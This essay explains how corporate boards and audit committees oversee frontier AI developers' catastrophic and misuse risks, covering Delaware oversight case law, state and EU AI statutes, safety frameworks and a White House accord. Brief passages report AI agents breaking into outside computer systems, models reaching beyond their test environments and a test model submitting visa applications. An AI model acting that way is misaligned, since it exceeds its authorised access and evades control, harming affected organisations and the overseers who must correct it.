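# How boards and audit committees should oversee AI developers' catastrophic and misuse risks

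## Boards, committees and the risks AI developers create

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company. In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the strategy and the budget. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company from day to day. The directors' job is to set limits, ask questions and make the few decisions too large to delegate, not to run the company alongside management.

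Companies of every kind work this way, including the few that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Those models could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, and it is far from clear that a board's usual practices suit these dangers.

### What directors know, and who tells them

Most directors of a large American company have no other job there, and many boards meet fewer than ten times a year. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, treats it as the basic constraint on the whole system that directors serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on information others give them. That information comes in a pack of papers, often several hundred pages long, which executives and their staff write and send out some days before the meeting. The executives choose what goes in and how to word the bad news. Directors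 can be misled even if nobody lies, because a director who never hears of a failed test has no reason to ask about it.

Directors can look beyond the board pack by hiring their own advisers, talking to staff without the chief executive in the room, and hearing directly from internal auditors, the employees who check whether the company's controls work. They need some knowledge of the subject to use these sources well. The accounting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), and 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills. But when asked about their board's next recruit, 81% called a fit with the board's culture very important, and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise.

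A full board cannot examine every subject in detail, so it delegates some to committees of a few directors each. The audit committee oversees the company's financial reporting and its auditors. Some companies also have a risk committee, which may go by another name and oversees either risk in general or safety in particular. Delegating saves the other directors time, but they keep their own legal duty to oversee the company.

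### How the audit committee came to hold risk

The modern American audit committee is largely a product of accounting fraud. After Enron collapsed in 2001 and WorldCom in 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made the audit committees of listed companies, rather than management, responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The act also required every committee member to be independent of the company and the committee to set up a channel for complaints about accounting. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange adopted listing rules that also required the audit committee to discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management. The rules left managing risk to the chief executive and let companies give the main work on risk to another committee, provided that the audit committee still reviewed the process in general terms.

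That modest duty to discuss led boards to assign new risks to the audit committee by default. Cybersecurity is the clearest case. Morrison (2025) reported in *Audit Committee Oversight* that 64% of S&P 500 companies now disclose that the audit committee oversees cyber risk, up from 39% earlier in the same series of annual reviews. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditors of American public companies, wrote more broadly in *Closing the Transparency Gap* (2025) that audit committees now oversee emerging risks as well as financial reporting and the external auditor.

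Giving audit committees oversight of these risks makes some sense, because they already know how to question a control and follow up a weakness. But they learned to do this with financial accounts, where an auditor can compare a reported figure with an invoice or a bank balance. There are no comparable records for a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### One risk through a normal year

A hypothetical retailer holds the payment details of four million customers. In January its risk team asks each department what could go wrong and records the answers in the risk register, the company's list of risks. One entry describes criminals entering through an outdated server and copying the customer records, after which the company loses business and pays fines. The entry needs a risk owner, a named person who answers for keeping the risk within agreed limits. Here the owner is the head of information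 security.

She scores the risk on a scale of one to five, giving it four for likelihood and five for impact, which multiply to twenty. Then she considers the controls the company already has, such as encryption and quick repairs to faulty software, and lowers the likelihood to two. The new score, ten, is the residual risk. The board has set its risk tolerance, the most risk of this kind that it will accept, at eight, so she must either propose more work or ask the directors to accept the excess.

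Between meetings, she watches two numbers. The count of attempted break-ins is a key risk indicator, because a rise suggests the danger is growing. The share of urgent software fixes that staff finish within fourteen days is a key control indicator, because it shows whether a safeguard is working.

By May all this is one line in the audit committee's quarterly paper, with a score of ten, an amber mark and an arrow showing no change. The committee has perhaps fifteen minutes for the whole register. One director asks whether the repair figure covers the online shop the company bought last year. It does not. The chair asks for a corrected figure, and the secretary records the question and the promised action in the minutes. In September the corrected figure is much worse, the owner raises the score to fifteen, and the committee supports her request for more engineers. Internal auditors test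 the repairs in the autumn, the chair reports to the full board, and in January the risk team opens the register again.

Other industries follow much the same order. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of practice across many industries that found five common steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and then control and monitoring. The routine depends on unstated conditions. Retailers lose customer records often enough for a likelihood score to be meaningful, and a question raised in May could wait until September.

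### Catastrophic risk and misuse risk

"Catastrophic" is a loose word in most boardrooms, but California's legislature has put numbers on it. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, whose text appears in State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident:

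- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature excluded harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

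Misuse risk is the chance that people use a model to do serious harm. "Misuse" describes the cause of a harm and "catastrophic" describes its size, so the two categories partly overlap. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, works on that overlap. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he defined a major AI-enabled terrorist incident by the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Ten thousand small frauds committed with a model's help would also be misuse, and might cost more in total, but none would come near the statutory threshold on its own.

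A model can also cause harm that nobody intends. This can happen when an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, goes beyond what its developer or user allowed. Harvard Gazette reported that in 2026 agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and public bodies in the United States and Australia. Such an accident is not misuse, but it can be catastrophic under California's definition, which includes evading control.

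Under the list's wording, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside that item, however large the damage, even though it is clearly misuse. A board could easily copy this gap into its own risk register.

The cause of a harm matters to directors because misuse and rogue agents require different safeguards. Casper listed safety measures in the model itself, filters around it and monitoring of users as safeguards against misuse. He thought that a developer that uses all of them can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so, as long as it keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters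 and monitoring. Safeguards against rogue agents include tight limits on what an agent is allowed to access and a reliable way to stop it.

Catastrophic and misuse risks differ from ordinary business risk in who bears the loss. If a retailer's records leak, the company pays fines and compensation, and its shareholders are poorer. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that catastrophe is different because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and no payment can compensate people who have died. The article advocates delaying the developers' share sales, but readers can accept its point about payment without supporting that proposal.

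Company documents tend to merge the risks a developer creates for others with the risks to the company itself. Bhaskar Chakravorti, writing in Fortune, examined the risk section of Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, which runs to 69,800 words. According to a Ukrainian summary of his article, UA.News' *Бхаскар Чакраворті запропонував Anthropic подати заяву про суспільні ризики ШІ*, he found that the filing covers catastrophic risks and uncontrolled agents mostly as potential costs to Anthropic and its shareholders. That focus suits a prospectus, but it would be a poor basis for a risk register because harm to outsiders would count only to the extent that it cost the company money.

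It is awkward for an AI developer's board to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A retailer's directors can decide how much data loss to accept, since their own shareholders carry most of the cost. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the acceptable level for AI through a democratic process, as in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. No regulator has done this for frontier AI, so developers set the level themselves, usually without stating it.

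### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers have created safety frameworks to address these risks, mostly without reference to the risk register or the literature behind it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The best known early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, agreed to publish their own. California now requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and review it at least once a year.

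The main mechanism is the capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers duties once a model reaches it. Suppose a developer decides that a model that can plan and carry out a certain kind of network intrusion would give criminal groups serious help. It builds a test for that skill and runs it on each new model. If a model has the skill, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place and show that they work before release.

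Campos and colleagues put this in the terms of the register. The test result is a key risk indicator, the measured strength of the safeguards is a key control indicator, and any two of the indicators and the risk tolerance determine the third. If the board will accept no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure (their example), and the model has reached a given level of skill, then the safeguards must meet a certain minimum. They add that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice the developer can mostly vary only the model's capability. The retailer's committee could pay for more engineers, but a developer's committee may find that the only effective measure is to hold the model back.

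A board that relies on these frameworks faces two problems. First, Campos and colleagues found that no developer had explicitly set such a tolerance, and they warned that risk can then rise gradually with each model while the safeguards become less adequate. Second, developers write the frameworks themselves and can change them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

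### How large companies assign the oversight of AI

A fair amount of data shows which directors oversee AI at large American companies. Nearly all of it comes from proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Pat Niemann of the accounting firm EY reviewed the 80 Fortune 100 companies that had filed by the end of July 2025 (EY, 2025). *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) covers the S&P 100 for Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. *Mind the Governance Gap* (ISS, 2026), from Glass Lewis's competitor ISS, covers the most companies, and *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) has the most recent figures.

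| Source | Sample | Oversight of AI | Policy or expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemann | 80 Fortune 100 companies, 2025 | 48% cite AI in the board's oversight of risk; about 40% assign it to a committee, usually audit | 44% mention AI in directors' qualifications |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | 54% disclose board oversight; of these, 63% name a committee and 37% the full board | 45% have an AI policy |
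| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | 8% disclose board oversight | 9% have an AI policy; 16% have a director with AI skills |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 | 17% have a technology committee | 37% cite AI experience for at least one director |

The gap between 8% and 54% is probably mostly due to company size, since ISS counted thousands of smaller companies, and partly due to different rules for what counts as disclosure. The upward trend is clearer, as the share of companies in Niemann's sample that assign AI to a committee rose from 11% to about 40% in one year. He also noticed that companies that assign AI to a committee other than audit describe the committee's work on it more fully and more often include it in the committee's charter.

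These numbers are of little use to a company that builds frontier models, because they come almost entirely from companies that buy AI or add it to their products, and they mostly cover risks to those companies. The directors in the PwC survey worried most about cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property (69%), then about large investments without clear returns (44%). *Recent Developments for Directors* (Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues) gives a similar list from company filings, adding reputational harm, regulation and biased or inaccurate output. While a bank may fear becoming a victim of AI-assisted fraud, a developer's board has to ask whether people are using its own product to commit fraud or do something much worse.

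The samples also miss many frontier AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when these proxy statements were filed, and the percentages don't show the few listed developers separately. Even for developers in the sample, the figures reflect only what each company disclosed, which may be very little. Meta's proxy statement assigns AI development and its risks to the Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, so Meta counts as a company with board oversight of AI. Wenger found little else in the statement on the subject, and nothing on the directors' skills or continuing education.

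## What the law and voluntary commitments ask of a board

Shareholders can learn from a proxy statement like Meta's which directors oversee AI, but not what the law expects of those directors. Directors' duties are governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are, and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's judges have developed a duty of oversight over thirty years, in cases about kickbacks, banking, ice cream and aircraft. A few AI developers are not covered by Delaware law. For example, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

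### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which is roughly to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which is to act honestly in its interest. Most large companies have a charter clause that spares directors from personally paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but the clause cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty.

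The duty of oversight began with a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit, suing the directors on behalf of the company, which would receive any damages. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He expected few shareholders to win on this ground, which he called "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Lawyers still quote the phrase, as in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

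The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's idea in Stone v. Ritter in 2006, after AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors can breach the duty by never setting up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring it. Both are forms of bad faith, according to *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Midpage's summary of a later case. Bad faith counts as disloyalty, so the charter clause does not protect directors who act in bad faith. AmSouth's directors still won, because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to the board and the court did not accept the programme's failure as proof of bad faith.

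### Blue Bell and "mission critical" risks

Shareholders who sued directors for failures of oversight rarely got past the first stage of the case until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, whose business is almost entirely ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Many customers fell ill and three died, and the court unanimously revived the claim against the directors, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

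Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety (Willkie, 2019). Management reported to the board on operations but chose whether those reports covered food safety. The judges wrote that the duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if this were enough for a subject that was "essential and mission critical" (quoted in JD Supra). The company answered that it had followed the food regulator's rules and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court rejected this defence because the staff's actions did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety.

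Judges have usually used the "mission critical" test ever since. They have applied it to a drug company's compliance with federal medicines rules and to a car-parts maker's financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

### Boeing

Boeing is the closest precedent for an AI developer, because its directors oversaw a complicated product that could kill hundreds of people at once. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, the MCAS flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By 2020 the crashes had cost the company about $22.5 billion, according to Quimbee's case brief on *In re Boeing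 Co. Derivative Litigation*.

Shareholders sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery (*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021), and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn accepted that they had alleged both kinds of breach. According to The D&O Diary's (2021) summary of her ruling, the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored warning signs between that crash and the next.

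Boeing's audit committee reviewed risks to the company's accounts, public disclosures and legal compliance. But the yearly update it received on compliance risk did not cover aircraft safety, no board committee had aircraft safety in its charter, and the full board set aside no regular time for it. The shareholders argued that the directors had relied on occasional safety reports from management and on the audit committee's broad mandate to monitor financial risk, according to Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims*. Some managers and engineers knew of serious safety concerns, but Boeing had no regular channel for bringing these to the board.

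The response to the first crash was worse in some ways, because by then the directors knew something was wrong. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took about a week to write to them and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. The board held its first call about the crash in late November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed two weeks later. The board created a committee for aircraft safety only after that second crash.

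Zurn let the shareholders proceed on all but one of their claims against the directors and dismissed the case against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing.

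The ruling also made record-keeping more important. Shareholders can demand to see a company's records before they sue. The law firm Weil (2021) highlighted Zurn's view that if the records a company hands over contain nothing in the directors' favour on some point, a judge may infer that nothing of the kind exists. Boards should therefore document their safety oversight as well as carry it out, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised.

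An AI developer could easily repeat Boeing's arrangement. Its audit committee might review what a cyberattack would cost the company, while the safety team briefs the board whenever the chief executive thinks it useful. The company would have risk oversight on paper, but no director would be responsible for asking whether its newest model could help a terrorist.

### Does the duty cover catastrophic misuse?

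The case for applying these precedents to AI developers is short:

1. Directors must try in good faith to monitor the risks that are mission critical for their company.
2. Catastrophic misuse of its models is a mission-critical risk for a company that builds frontier AI.
3. So the directors of such a company must try in good faith to monitor catastrophic misuse.

This argument is weakest when it is applied to risks, because Delaware's judges treat a company that breaks the law differently from one that takes a business risk that turns out badly. Citigroup's shareholders argued that its directors had ignored plain signs of trouble in the mortgage market before the bank lost billions. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009 because it did not want judges deciding in hindsight whether directors had weighed a business risk well. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed public safety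 rules, but no comparable rules existed for AI for most of the past decade.

In 2022, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed a shareholder claim against the directors of SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. It had emerged in 2020 that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in one of the company's updates, which went to as many as 18,000 customers. Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but outsiders had committed the crime, and the shareholders could not name a law that SolarWinds itself had broken. The directors had also assigned cybersecurity to a committee, although the full board went about two years without discussing it.

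If a criminal gang used a developer's model to attack a hospital, the directors would surely cite SolarWinds in their defense. A fair reply is that SolarWinds did not set out to make a tool that could do the hackers' work, whereas an AI developer tests its models for dangerous skills and records the results. A director who has seen a model cross a capability threshold has had a much more specific warning than SolarWinds' directors received. The recent cases also lend some support to a wider reading of the duty. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe these rulings, including *Boeing*, as following product safety disasters and concerning directors' failure to oversee "core risks," which need not involve breaking a law. It is still uncertain whether a Delaware judge would extend the duty that far for AI.

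The claim that catastrophic misuse is mission critical is easier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, so few risks seem more likely to qualify. The claim may also hold for Alphabet and Meta, even though they earn most of their money from advertising. Zurn treated aircraft safety as mission critical for Boeing, which also had several lines of business, including defence.

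The requirement of bad faith makes the duty much weaker than it sounds. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, and even a poor oversight system usually defeats that claim. Suppose a developer's risk committee spends ten minutes every quarter discussing a single amber risk score for misuse and records the discussion in its minutes. That would probably satisfy Caremark, even though it would be bad oversight of a catastrophic risk.

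Directors owe this duty to the company, not to the people its products harm. The derivative suit against Boeing's directors concerned what the crashes had cost Boeing, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims under other laws. People harmed by an AI model are in the same position. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI under a Californian computer-crime law (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Such suits may make directors more careful, since the company would have to pay, but they do little about harm too large for the company to pay for.

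An oversight claim also requires a loss to the company, so shareholders generally sue only after the disaster. Directors of food companies could learn from Blue Bell's mistakes and correct their own, but even one AI disaster could do unacceptable harm. An AI developer's directors would be foolish not to treat catastrophic misuse as mission critical, and they probably need a regular way of hearing about it, but the law does not require them to oversee it well.

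### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI turned its business arm into one in October 2025. Google, Meta and Nvidia are not public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. A director who votes to delay a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon can point to this duty if shareholders complain.

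Becoming a public benefit corporation is at best a partial answer to the problem that directors owe their duty only to the company. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. A decision about how to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests also satisfies the law if the directors were informed and free of conflicts and the decision was not one that no sensible person would make. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they generally need to hold 2% of the shares together, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A town that lost electricity in an AI-assisted attack would have no claim under either section.

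Public benefit status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but leaves the decision to them, so it matters who appoints them. Anthropic has given powers to a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. OpenAI has additional obligations under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

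### What AI statutes add

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, and how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

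The act gives directors a source of information about catastrophic risk that management does not control. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee accuses a particular officer or director, the company does not have to share the complaint with that person. Boeing's directors had no comparable channel for safety complaints in 2018. The act does not require a risk committee or specify how often directors must discuss catastrophic risk.

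SB 53 may also strengthen the duty of oversight. A developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, whereas before SB 53 took effect it was breaking a promise, which its directors could defend as a business decision. Delaware's courts have long held that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit, so a board that approves a release in breach of the framework would be much more exposed to liability than Citigroup's directors were. This argument is untested. The risk of liability also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to breach.

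New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law in most respects. It also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which California counts a developer as large.

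The European Union's AI Act carries larger penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The act places these duties on the company, while the accompanying Code of Practice covers how the company should divide responsibility for risk among its board, executives and staff.

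Together, these laws make it harder for a board to treat oversight of catastrophic risk as optional, though directors still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Tallarita's argument that boards cannot handle catastrophe

Tallarita argued in Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that good corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot be a long-term substitute for "the public governance of catastrophic risks", according to Board Agenda. He was writing shortly after OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". Investors, including Microsoft, pressured the board, and within about a week Altman was back and the company had new directors.

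Tallarita gave two main reasons. First, the profit motive tends to wear down even an inventive structure such as OpenAI's, a process that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". He allowed that someone might design a structure that resists it, but said nobody had. Second, if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

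In the meantime, Tallarita argues, a company that means to serve a social purpose has to limit the power of executives as well as investors. A director who is independent of management may still have no particular reason to care about safety. Outside scrutiny of the board's decisions might provide one, and it would help further if safe products were also profitable. Tallarita also wants directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it, because several members were AI experts. The more conventional business figures who replaced them, he thought, might have too little as well.

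A board cannot recall a model that has escaped control, but many of the important decisions come earlier, when the board can still refuse to let the model be trained or released. Having that authority may not be enough, though. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in 2023 when they fired the chief executive, and he was reinstated within days.

The Boeing 737 MAX case provides a better reply. Aviation had a specialist federal regulator that could ground any aircraft, but it still certified the 737 MAX, partly because it relied on Boeing's own engineers for much of the work. A public regulator may need a functioning board inside the company because the company knows things the regulator does not. National Law Review takes a similar view of AI, suggesting that the government could set minimum requirements for governance and independent testing and leave much of the technical detail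 to developers and evaluators. But the Boeing case also supports Tallarita. Regulators, starting with China's, grounded the aircraft after the second crash, while Boeing's board had spent the preceding months waiting.

Tallarita seems right that governments should set the limit, since most of the people at risk have no vote in the company. But his "transitional phase" may last a long time. According to Duball, President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and Congress is at an impasse. Until that changes, boards will make decisions that Tallarita would give to governments.

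### The White House Accord

The Trump administration is asking companies to improve their own governance as an alternative to legislation. On 29 September 2026 the president and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord fills one page, and Infosecurity Magazine reported a second page for the signatures.

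The oversight framework has four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without being told to. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

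Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to National Law Review. The signatories did agree that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. They left out most of what would make an audit credible, such as who qualifies as independent, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that there is no common testing method. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

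In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force would run a working group on the accord and build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, and that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

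On 3 December the task force met the signatories and set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
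| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have an independent committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report, which judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but still called the accord nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. But their order is odd, because companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for an auditor to check against. The board committees should meet by the day those standards are due. At that first meeting, a committee may be able to confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a document, but it will probably be too early for evidence that the controls work.

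This voluntary promise could still have legal consequences for directors. Until now, a developer's board could say that nobody had told it about a failed safeguard. Once an outside auditor reports to a committee of directors, they lose that excuse for anything the report covers, and Delaware law is hardest on directors who ignored a warning. If a committee reads that a filter against weapons requests does not work, and fails to act before someone gets past it, shareholders will have much of the evidence of bad faith that they usually lack.

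## Who owns a risk, who monitors it and who audits it

When a board committee learns that a filter against weapons requests does not work, it needs to know who has to repair it. If the safety team as a whole is responsible, the filter may still be broken three months later with no one person accountable. Companies try to prevent this by naming an owner for each risk, having other staff monitor the owner's work, and having auditors check both the owners and the monitors.

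### What a risk owner answers for

It is easy to confuse a risk's owner with other people who have a part in the same risk. The retailer's head of information security owned the risk of stolen customer records, but her engineers installed the software fixes, and only the directors could accept a score above their limit. At an AI developer, the risk that criminals use a model to write malicious software might involve:

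- the risk owner, perhaps the executive in charge of the product, who answers for keeping the risk within the board's limit;
- the control operator, such as the engineer who runs the filter against requests for malicious code, who answers for that one safeguard;
- the person who accepts the residual risk, often the chief executive, who decides to go ahead despite the danger that remains;
- the board, which sets the limit, oversees the other three and can overrule them.

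The engineer can do her job perfectly while the owner fails. Suppose her filter catches 99% of the requests she designed it to catch, but criminals have learned to split a request into harmless-looking pieces. The filter works as intended, but the risk is still above the limit. The owner has to notice this and then pay for another safeguard or restrict the product.

The power to accept a risk should be separate from ownership of it, because an owner who could accept any amount of risk would never miss a target. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote a passage from OpenAI's framework that makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Under the Anthropic policy they examined, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Neither company had published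 a numerical limit on the risk it would impose on society, so outsiders cannot tell which of these decisions should go to the board.

Campos and colleagues recommend senior managers as risk owners. A safety researcher who has no authority to delay a launch cannot keep its risk within a limit, even if the risk register lists the researcher as the owner. They also recommend a chief risk officer who runs the risk management process but owns none of the risks, since an officer who owned risks would be advising on her own decisions.

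### The Three Lines Model

The most common way to arrange these roles is the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published in 2020 as a revision of its older "three lines of defence". Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the problem it addresses. Companies now spread risk work across legal, compliance, security and other teams, which can end up doing some jobs twice and missing others. The model sorts everyone into three groups, here applied to a developer's filter against weapons requests:

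1. The first line makes and sells the product, and has the ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. At a developer this means the research teams that train models, the product teams that release them, and the executives above both. They build the filter and keep it running.
2. The second line gives the first line expert help, and also monitors and challenges it. Safety evaluators, security reviewers and risk and compliance staff belong here. They decide how strong the filter must be, try to get past it, and object if the product team wants to launch without it.
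3. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in building or approving anything. Internal auditors check whether the product team really runs the filter and whether the evaluators' tests of it are any good, and they report to the board.

Outside auditors and regulators come on top of the three lines and are more independent than any of them.

A developer's safety staff can belong to either of the first two lines. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are in the first line, because they help make the product. Colleagues who test whether it refuses, and advise on its release, are in the second, because they monitor it. If the same people do both, they are checking their own work. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to, since the officer both approved decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw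 compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line better, because it reviews test results and makes recommendations, although the company's leaders can decide without it.

According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance, but it also has critics. One danger is that each line relies on the next. A product team might ship a weak filter because it expects the evaluators to catch the problem, and the evaluators might approve the filter because they expect audit to check it later. The best protection is to name a single owner in the product or research team, who cannot shift responsibility to a later line.

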